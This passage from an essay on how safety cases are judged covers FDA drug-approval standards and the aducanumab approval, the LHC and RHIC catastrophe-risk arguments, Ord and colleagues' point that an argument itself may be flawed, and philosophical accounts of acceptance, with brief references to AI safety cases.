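Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA still delegates much of its certification work, but it must once again approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. The law also penalises managers who interfere with those employees' work.

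## Drug approval in the United States

For most medicines, the FDA, the American drug regulator, can require large trials that compare patients who got the drug with similar patients who did not. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have to approve an airliner without being able to measure how often it will crash. American law defines what counts as proof for a drug, and the FDA often asks outside scientists to judge the results before it decides. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had supported it.

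### How controlled trials became the proof

The United States began requiring review of drugs before sale after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* puts the number of deaths at 105. In 1938 Congress required companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe, but they still did not have to show that it worked.

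That changed because of thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. It caused birth defects in thousands of babies. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to clear the application. Kelsey, who did not know about the birth defects, held the drug up because the company's evidence was poor, and later because some users had reported nerve damage.

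The thalidomide disaster was about safety, but it led to a law that also covered effectiveness because a drug bill was already before Congress. *Orphans in the Market* explains that Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced the bill mainly to control the industry and lower drug prices, but could not find enough support. After thalidomide, Congress dropped most of the measures on price competition, added stronger requirements on safety and effectiveness, and passed the bill in October 1962.

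Since then, a company has had to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) quotes the legal definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from it that the drug does what the company claims. The legal standard therefore includes the judgement of scientific peers, though officials decide whether a drug meets it.

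Companies disputed what the requirement for substantial evidence ruled out. When the FDA tried to remove Panalba, a popular combination of antibiotics, from the market, its maker cited years of sales and the doctors who prescribed it. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success was not substantial evidence. People who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" relied on a similar record.

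FDA rules issued in 1963 divided trials into phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 they look for signs that it helps patients, and in phase 3 they run large trials to confirm the benefit and find less common side effects. The company has to name the main outcome it will measure before it sees the results. If it could choose afterwards among 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of seeming to improve at least one.

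For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. A useless drug typically has about one chance in 40 of passing a single trial by luck, and so about one in 1,600 of passing two independent trials. If one success out of two were enough, the chance would be about one in 20.

The standard has loosened since. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, and confirm the benefit to patients later. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. By 2024, 66% of newly approved drugs relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. In February 2026 two FDA leaders announced that one trial would be the default, according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026). Both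 have since left the agency, and its revised draft guidance does not explicitly adopt their default.

### Reputation and visible mistakes

Newspapers credited Kelsey with saving American children, and the FDA became known as the public's protector. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the agency's power over drug companies comes from this reputation, and that its officials act to preserve it.

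They have to do so before several audiences, including Congress, companies, doctors, scientists, patients and the general public. Scientists may look for technical skill, companies for predictable procedures and patients for compassion. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public believes the agency has kept people safe and generally "gets it right".

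Journalists can interview patients injured by a harmful drug that the FDA approved, but when the FDA refuses a good drug, the families of people who die of their disease usually never learn that a drug could have helped. An agency that cares about its reputation will therefore tend to be cautious, even when both mistakes would lead to the same number of deaths.

Studies from the 1970s seemed to confirm this. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law. But some of the missing drugs may not have worked, and Peltzman's critics pointed out that the decline had begun before the law.

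A refusal becomes much more visible when patients organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency loosened its rules over the next few years. Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) covers 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease received more press coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. The theory predicts this correlation, but the correlation doesn't prove that pressure sped up approval. A rich patient group might also help a company recruit for its trials and submit a better application.

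*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds it less insightful about "what makes regulators tick". Concern for reputation can explain both caution when scientists are watching and speed when patients are, so Carpenter's theory needs an independent way to tell which audience matters most.

### The charge of capture

The rival account is that the drug industry controls its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The consumer group Public Citizen claims in *Outrage of the Month* that the FDA's increasingly cosy relationship with drug companies has eroded its standards over three decades.

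Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that now cover most of the cost of reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Critics often cite this funding as a sign that the industry has captured the agency, but Carpenter and three colleagues reported in 2003 that the number of reviewers had affected speed more than the source of their pay. Faster reviews alone are therefore poor evidence of capture.

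The FDA's treatment of its outside advisers is a better test. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the votes. When the agency went against a vote, it tended to approve the drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review that covers this study, adds that officials usually did not reconvene the advisers before approving a drug the advisers had voted against. The review suggests that the FDA uses advisers to lend legitimacy to its decisions and avoids them when they might embarrass it. That would fit both Carpenter's theory and capture.

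### Advisers and serviceable truth

Carpenter and the critics of capture ask what pushes officials towards a decision. In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff asked how scientific advice works, using cases from the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency. She found that advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than beforehand, according to her summary of the book in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*.

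The line matters because it determines who makes the final decision. It seems like scientists should judge whether a blood test predicts heart attacks, and officials should decide how well it must predict them before the FDA approves a drug that improves the test result. Asking whether the test is "good enough" combines the two questions.

Jasanoff described the resulting contest in a 1987 article. Opponents of a decision expose uncertainties in the evidence, and officials then have to assemble a plausible scientific justification for what they want to do. All sides call a question "science" or "policy" according to who they think should answer it, a practice sociologists call boundary work.

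Officials need their advisers to provide what Jasanoff called "serviceable truth". In *Serviceable Truths*, Jasanoff (2015) repeats her original definition of the term, a state of knowledge that "satisfies tests of scientific acceptability and supports reasoned decision making". It must also assure people exposed to a risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests to a demand for impossible certainty. A regulator can therefore act before scientists have settled a question, but not on evidence that fails the scientists' own tests.

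### Two trials that disagreed

Biogen designed aducanumab to clear amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Scientists disagreed about whether removing the plaques would slow the dementia. In 2015 the company began two phase 3 trials, Study 301 and Study 302, in patients with early Alzheimer's. It stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed.

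The results changed with three more months of data. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In Study 301, the high dose did not help. Biogen argued that too few patients in Study 301 had received the full dose for long enough. That might be true, but the company looked for the explanation only after seeing the results. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* argues that analyses of this kind should be used to suggest hypotheses for a new trial, not to decide whether a drug works. The drug could also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain.

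*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together, and over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The agency's statisticians took part at first, but after they raised concerns, they were not invited to further meetings of the working group.

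The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the outside advisers. The agency had previously done this only for cancer drugs and only when its staff agreed about the evidence, but this time they disagreed. FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's part of the document. An internal FDA review later concluded that the joint document was inappropriate but found nothing improper in the earlier collaboration.

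| Who judged the evidence | What they considered | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| FDA statistical reviewer, September 2019 | Whether there was substantial evidence that the drug worked | No |
| Outside advisers, November 2020 | Whether Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence that it worked | 10 against, 1 uncertain |
| FDA policy council, April 2021 | Ordinary approval | Unfavourable |
| Senior FDA officials, later in April 2021 | Accelerated approval because the drug removes plaques | Mostly in favour, with the head of biostatistics against |

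### Approval on a different claim

The last row of the table gives the basis for the drug's approval. The advisers had rejected the argument that aducanumab slowed patients' decline, and the FDA did not overrule them on that point. It approved the drug on 7 June 2021 because the drug had removed plaques in every trial that measured them, an effect the FDA judged "reasonably likely" to help patients. In safety case terms, officials replaced the top claim with a weaker one that they had never put to the advisers.

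Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chairman in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021), writing that the accelerated route existed for drugs whose ultimate benefit was still uncertain. But at the November meeting he had told the advisers that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". In its 2018 guidance, the FDA had also said that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit.

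Officials replied that newer evidence had changed their assessment. They relied partly on early trials of two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* calls it unusual to cite unapproved products in support of another company's drug. Lecanemab, however, was partly Biogen's. *Ignoring the Experts* (2022) adds that the FDA's own analysis had not shown that changes in amyloid correlated with changes in patients' thinking or daily functioning.

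Accounts differ on when the idea of using a surrogate arose. Carpenter, on the political science site Good Authority, cites a press report that Dunn and Biogen had agreed on it during private contacts in 2019. The House committees found that accelerated approval was on a list of options in June 2019, but that officials do not seem to have considered it seriously until the policy council's unfavourable response in April 2021. The committees had far more documents, so their account is probably more reliable. It indicates that officials chose the new standard about three weeks after it became clear that the drug would probably fail the old one.

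### What happened to the drug

Three of the advisers resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor and a co-author of Daval's study, who called the decision "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Carpenter cites a poll in which 87% of physicians disagreed with the approval and 68% of neurologists did not plan to prescribe the drug.

The FDA approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's, though the trials had covered only the early stages. It narrowed the label a month later. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, then halved it, and earned just $3 million from the drug in 2021. European and Japanese regulators declined to approve the drug that December, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in approved studies.

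The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish a trial testing whether the drug benefited patients. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024, so the trial will not be completed. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the company cited its other priorities and denied any concern about safety or effectiveness.

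Later trials of other drugs that target amyloid had mixed results. In a 2022 trial with 1,795 patients, those given lecanemab declined 27% less than those given a placebo, and the FDA later gave the drug ordinary approval. In the same year Roche's gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed in two trials. The officials who relied on amyloid in 2021 now look less reckless, but lecanemab's success doesn't show that aducanumab worked. It also can't explain why the FDA approved aducanumab, since nobody had those results at the time.

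### Which theory fits

Carpenter's theory explains the approval better if patients count as an audience. Otherwise it predicts a refusal, because the drug had serious side effects and a doubtful benefit, and the advisers' vote gave officials an easy way to say no. But more than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and the FDA had approved no new treatment for it since 2003, so a refusal would have been highly visible. BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer’s approval* (2021) reports that the responsible officials said conversations with patients and carers who would accept uncertainty had influenced them. Officials have an obvious reason, though, to mention patients instead of the company. And someone using the theory in 2020 could not have said which audience would have more influence.

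Carpenter's theory is more convincing as an explanation of what came next. Patients can't easily tell whether a drug is slowing a disease that would have progressed anyway, so they and their doctors have to trust whoever judged the trials. When doctors and insurers stopped trusting this approval, it lost most of its practical value.

The close collaboration is the best evidence for capture, but other facts fit that theory badly. Drug companies had failed for two decades to get Alzheimer's treatments past the same agency. The FDA suggested the broad label, while some of Biogen's own staff worried that it would damage the company's credibility. The statisticians and the policy council resisted approval, so Biogen had at most won over part of the agency. Dunn had thought early on that Study 302 might be "a home run". An official who believes in a drug and works beside its maker for a year may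 come to see the evidence as the company does, without any bribe or promise of a job. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture".

Three law professors, Heled, Rutschman and Vertinsky, offer another explanation in *Regulatory Reactivity in FDA's Approval of Aduhelm*, published in The Regulatory Review. They argue that an agency under pressure can follow the letter of the law while abandoning its usual standards, and that courts rarely intervene because the agency's official reasons look adequate. This describes the Aduhelm approval well, but they leave open whether the decisive pressure came from patients or companies.

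Jasanoff's work best explains how officials could approve a drug that their peers had rejected. The officials treated the advisers' objection as an answer to one scientific question, then turned to a different one, and classed the remaining doubt as something patients and doctors could weigh. The result hardly met her definition of a serviceable truth, though, because the agency avoided the obvious test of whether outside scientists would accept the surrogate.

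Her account does not explain why officials wanted to approve the drug. Most likely, a few of them believed in it and felt the urgency of patients who had nothing else, and the accelerated route gave them a lawful way to act on that belief. It is hard to establish how much Biogen influenced this belief, partly because the FDA kept no official record of at least 66 of its calls and email exchanges with the company.

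## The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre ring and collides them at higher energies than any earlier machine. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started it up in 2008, while critics warned that it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Unlike the FDA, which approved aducanumab against the judgement of its outside advisers, CERN had most of the relevant scientists on its side, and many of them hoped to use the machine.

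### The Brookhaven papers

A similar scare had begun in 1999 over Brookhaven National Laboratory's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides heavy nuclei such as gold. The main fear was that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but that his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to examine the disaster scenarios.

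*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that well-established physical laws firmly excluded all of the scenarios. It also cited the Moon as evidence, since cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck it for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. A group at CERN used stars in a similar way in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* If cosmic rays produced dangerous strangelets when they collided in space, some would end up inside new stars, and astronomers would see more stars explode than they do. From this the group calculated that running RHIC for ten years had at most a one in 50 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth.

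The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found serious mistakes in how both groups interpreted their results. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the Brookhaven group described its weakest limit on the risk, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a limit of one in 50 million per decade allows up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years, so the limit was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

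In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed how the error in the Brookhaven analysis arose. If RHIC were almost certain to produce a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a killer strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have survived with a probability of e^(−1), or about 37%, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

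Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population to get expected deaths. Even the CERN group's limit of one in 50 million gave up to 120 deaths, and he doubted that any government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd". These figures are upper limits, as Kent stresses, and the real risk may well have been zero.

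After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors tightened their limits tenfold, withdrew the reassuring descriptions and declined to say how much risk was acceptable. Kent (2000) reports in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they also conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the limits based on observation. They still thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

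### How white dwarfs closed the gap

In 1999, physicists had also given an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how this argument changed. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has extra dimensions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. The next year, a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned work on what would happen if black holes did not evaporate.

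The result was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). A CERN safety group summarised the paper and extended its argument to other dangers in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

The argument begins with cosmic rays. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10^22 of them have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

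However, cosmic-ray collisions differ from the LHC's in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a product could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. An electrically charged black hole from a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or, if it were too heavy for that, inside the Sun, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. But a neutral one would pass through the Earth and hardly touch anything, so the Earth's survival is little evidence that a neutral black hole would be harmless if it stayed.

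In theory, a stable black hole should not exist at the collider, because if ordinary particles can combine into a black hole, it should be able to decay back into them almost immediately. Most of these black holes would start with a charge, and losing it would depend on much the same quantum principles as decaying. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would lose its charge but not decay. They assumed that this could happen anyway and asked how fast the black hole would grow.

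In theories where the LHC could make black holes, gravity is far stronger than usual over very short distances. If the extra strength fades within about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to destroy the planet before the Sun dies. If it reaches further, the black hole could destroy the Earth much sooner, perhaps in only tens of thousands of years if there are two extra dimensions.

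White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, provide evidence against those more dangerous possibilities. Cosmic rays hit them too, and they are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star much faster than it could consume the Earth. If gravity's extra strength reached beyond about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs could not survive for more than a billion years, as some that astronomers observe have done. The two parts of the argument overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every distance. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide further evidence, though it depends more on what the most energetic cosmic rays consist of. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value least favourable to their conclusion, such as the fastest possible black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

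For strangelets, the safety group could use data from RHIC. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected at 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace, and the LHC's collisions would be at least as hot.

### Who reviewed the argument

Four of the safety group's five members worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth worked at a research institute in Moscow. One of the four was Mangano, whose own paper the group's report relied on. Giddings worked at the University of California but, Johnson notes, was expecting a visiting position at CERN. The peer-reviewed journal *Physical Review D* published his paper with Mangano. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the safety group's report, and so did others in the field. *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008), by KET, a committee of German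 particle physicists, answered the warnings of Otto Rössler, a professor at Tübingen, by ruling out any black hole that could swallow the Earth.

The conclusion was worded more strongly as it passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group, which relied on their paper, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee called the group's report "proof". Meanwhile, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that nobody could yet rule out the danger. Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of Plaga's points in the days before the LHC was due to start.

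### The lawsuits

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The federal court there could hear the case only if America's part in the project was a "major Federal action" under environmental law. According to *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) because a "speculative fear of future harm" gave Wagner no right to sue and an American ruling would not have bound CERN.

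Germany's constitutional court, the BVerfG (2010), came closer to the substance when it considered a complaint from a German woman living in Zurich. It held that scientists must be able to practically rule out any apocalyptic harm from an experiment. But it also held that judges cannot settle scientific disputes and that the government may rely on established knowledge. The complainant had to present a coherent case that a danger existed, and could not simply point out that no experiment had refuted a warning. The court reasoned that accepting such an argument would make large experiments in basic physics almost impossible.

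Johnson (2009) observes in *The Black Hole Case* that procedural obstacles had kept every lawsuit over the LHC from reaching a ruling on the merits. The German judges later deferred to their government, which had accepted the view of most physicists. The courts' decisions therefore add almost nothing to the evidence that the LHC was safe.

### What persuaded physicists

Many physicists were probably convinced before they read the 2008 papers. John Ellis, the first-named author of the safety group's report, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". Johnson says this appears to confirm that the researchers were working towards a result they wanted. But Ellis also said that every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument, and that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate safety. He may only have meant that he already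 had a good argument. The simple version of that argument doesn't cover slow, neutral black holes, though, so anyone who relied on it alone was more confident than it justified.

The Brookhaven team's reaction to Kent also suggests that people were persuaded mainly by theory. The team could withdraw its reassurances about the numbers without changing its conclusion because it had never relied on the numbers to reach it.

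Giddings and Mangano used evidence from white dwarfs to give people who doubted Hawking radiation another reason to accept the conclusion. Astronomers had measured cosmic rays and the ages of stars for their own purposes, and anyone with the right training could repeat the calculation without CERN's permission. In 2016, Sokolov and Pshirkov's *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* reworked the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful, using an improved method and some new astrophysical scenarios. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic can't do anything similar, because much of the evidence is missing.

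Critics reply that few people outside the field could follow a calculation of about 90 pages, and that the people who could follow it wanted the collider. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there to do research, and Johnson thinks it might be impossible to find a particle physicist with no connection to such an experiment. He adds that a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias in the choice of assumptions. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to take part in the debate.

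Physicists' shared interest in running the collider probably helps explain why CERN was so eager to say the risk was "zero" and why the reviews were done by people close to CERN. It is a less convincing explanation of why the safety argument survived its critics. The argument relied on the ages of white dwarfs, which an author's bias can't change, and a physicist who found a fatal error would have had every reason to publish it. The fact that physicists would have died with everyone else is a weaker defence against the charge of bias, since Boeing's own interest in avoiding crashes did not prevent the 737 MAX disasters.

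Years of collisions without a disaster have not proved that the collider is safe, because a black hole that needed tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth would still be far too small to notice.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

CERN's physicists avoided giving a probability of disaster. When Ellis presented the report to colleagues in 2008, an audience member praised him for never using the word "probability", and Ellis agreed that he had avoided it deliberately. Critics could have multiplied any number above zero by the population of the Earth to make an easy argument.

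A number would also have been incomplete, according to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the risk if it is flawed. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The first term is 0.999 × one in a billion, and the second is one in 1,000 × one in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

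| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller hardly changes the total risk, but checking the argument until a flaw is ten times less likely cuts the total almost tenfold. Adding a second argument that is equally reliable and completely independent helps even more, because the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments in this way, though arguments that share an assumption can fail together.

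To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retraction rates. One study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This estimate leaves out errors that nobody notices, but biomedical papers may be a poor guide to physics.

They also suggest estimating separately whether the theory, the model and the calculation are good enough. Lord Kelvin wrongly put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory didn't account for radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another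 used metric.

The CERN group's strangelet argument has about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. Collider physics also has a record of mistakes. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the earlier analyses had ignored a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit on the risk of catastrophe was still below one in a trillion a year. An argument can therefore be flawed even when its conclusion is true, so the formula must also include the risk of catastrophe if the argument fails.

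The risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

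A physicist could reply that a flaw in one part of the argument would not invalidate the others. Even if the white dwarf calculation were wrong, for a disaster to happen the LHC would still have to make black holes, and they would have to lose their charge without decaying. Someone who thinks each of these very unlikely could defend a figure far below 0.15%, but would have to estimate probabilities that CERN's physicists preferred not to discuss.

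Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described possible mechanisms.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the *Challenger* launch, argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. The formula can still show what a developer would have to establish. If an AI company wants to meet the limit that Buhl and colleagues proposed, one chance in ten million a year, and its safety case has a 1% chance of being flawed, then the yearly risk given a flawed case would have to be below one in 100,000. The company would need a separate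 argument for that figure, because it could not rely on the flawed safety case.

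## Does acceptance show that a safety case is true?

Acceptance could be evidence that a safety case is true, but it isn't proof, because reviewers sometimes make mistakes. The FAA, for example, wrongly accepted Boeing's argument that the 737 MAX was safe. Most physicists accepted CERN's argument that the LHC was safe, and nobody has shown that they were wrong. How strong the evidence is depends on how often reviewers accept true cases and how often they accept false ones.

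### Symmetry as a method and as a doctrine

A researcher who follows Bloor's symmetry rule explains acceptance without appealing to truth. The researcher can follow this rule purely as a method. A historian, for example, can explain why a jury convicted someone without first deciding whether the defendant was guilty, and still think that the defendant either was or wasn't. Harry Collins has defended relativism as a method of this kind. He thinks sociologists should work as if the facts did not settle scientific disputes, because otherwise they may stop looking for social causes once they know who was right.

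Barry Barnes and Bloor went further in *Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge* (1982), denying that any standards of reasoning are really rational rather than just accepted by a particular community. On that view, someone who calls the Nimrod's safety case badly argued is only applying one community's standards to another's work.

The method doesn't commit anyone to this doctrine. The Nimrod's hot duct was dangerous whatever officials believed about it. Truth can also affect acceptance through evidence, because a system's safety affects its test results, which influence reviewers. But the evidence doesn't always reach them. A Boeing test pilot found that an unwanted MCAS activation could be catastrophic, but apparently nobody told the FAA. The agency's approval was poor evidence that MCAS was safe, since it would probably have approved MCAS whether or not it was safe. A researcher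 can use the symmetry rule to find out what reviewers saw and why it satisfied them, and then ask separately whether their acceptance was a good guide to the truth.

### Judging institutions by whether they lead people to the truth

The philosopher Alvin Goldman focused on that second question in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He proposed evaluating courts, scientific journals and other institutions by how well they lead people to true beliefs, measured by how strongly people believe the true answer. Someone who is 70% sure that a reactor is safe scores 0.7 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not. By this standard, a practice is good if it tends to raise people's scores across the questions they use it for.

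By Goldman's standard, a regulator's procedure fails as a way of informing people if the public ends up no closer to the truth, even if the regulator holds hearings, hires consultants and publishes its reasons. The procedure might still have other merits, such as giving those at risk a say, and Goldman did not claim that institutions should aim only for truth.

The score is hard to calculate in practice because someone has to know the truth first. Later trials can sometimes show whether the FDA was right about a drug, but no such check exists for a claim that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. As Goldman could reply, a practice may be reliable even if nobody can measure its reliability, but that gives a regulator little help in choosing a practice.

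### Acting on a claim without believing it

People who accept a safety case may not believe it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined believing a claim as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose what they accept, but they can't directly choose what they believe. For example, a defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial while privately believing the client is guilty.

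An official can likewise accept a safety case because a document of this type is legally sufficient, so the approval does not necessarily show what the official believes. Foreign regulators may have read too much into the FAA's approval when they relied on its certificate for the 737 MAX, since the FAA had delegated much of the judgement to Boeing. On Cohen's distinction, acceptance is also voluntary, so officials are responsible for accepting a case in a way that they are not responsible for finding its argument convincing.

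Acceptance in Cohen's sense, which means adopting a claim as a premise, is narrower than accepting a safety case for a decision. The official who let 5,000 students use the chemistry tutor accepted the case without adopting "this model is safe" as a premise, because the reasons for allowing the trial held even if the model was unsafe.

### How much evidence is enough

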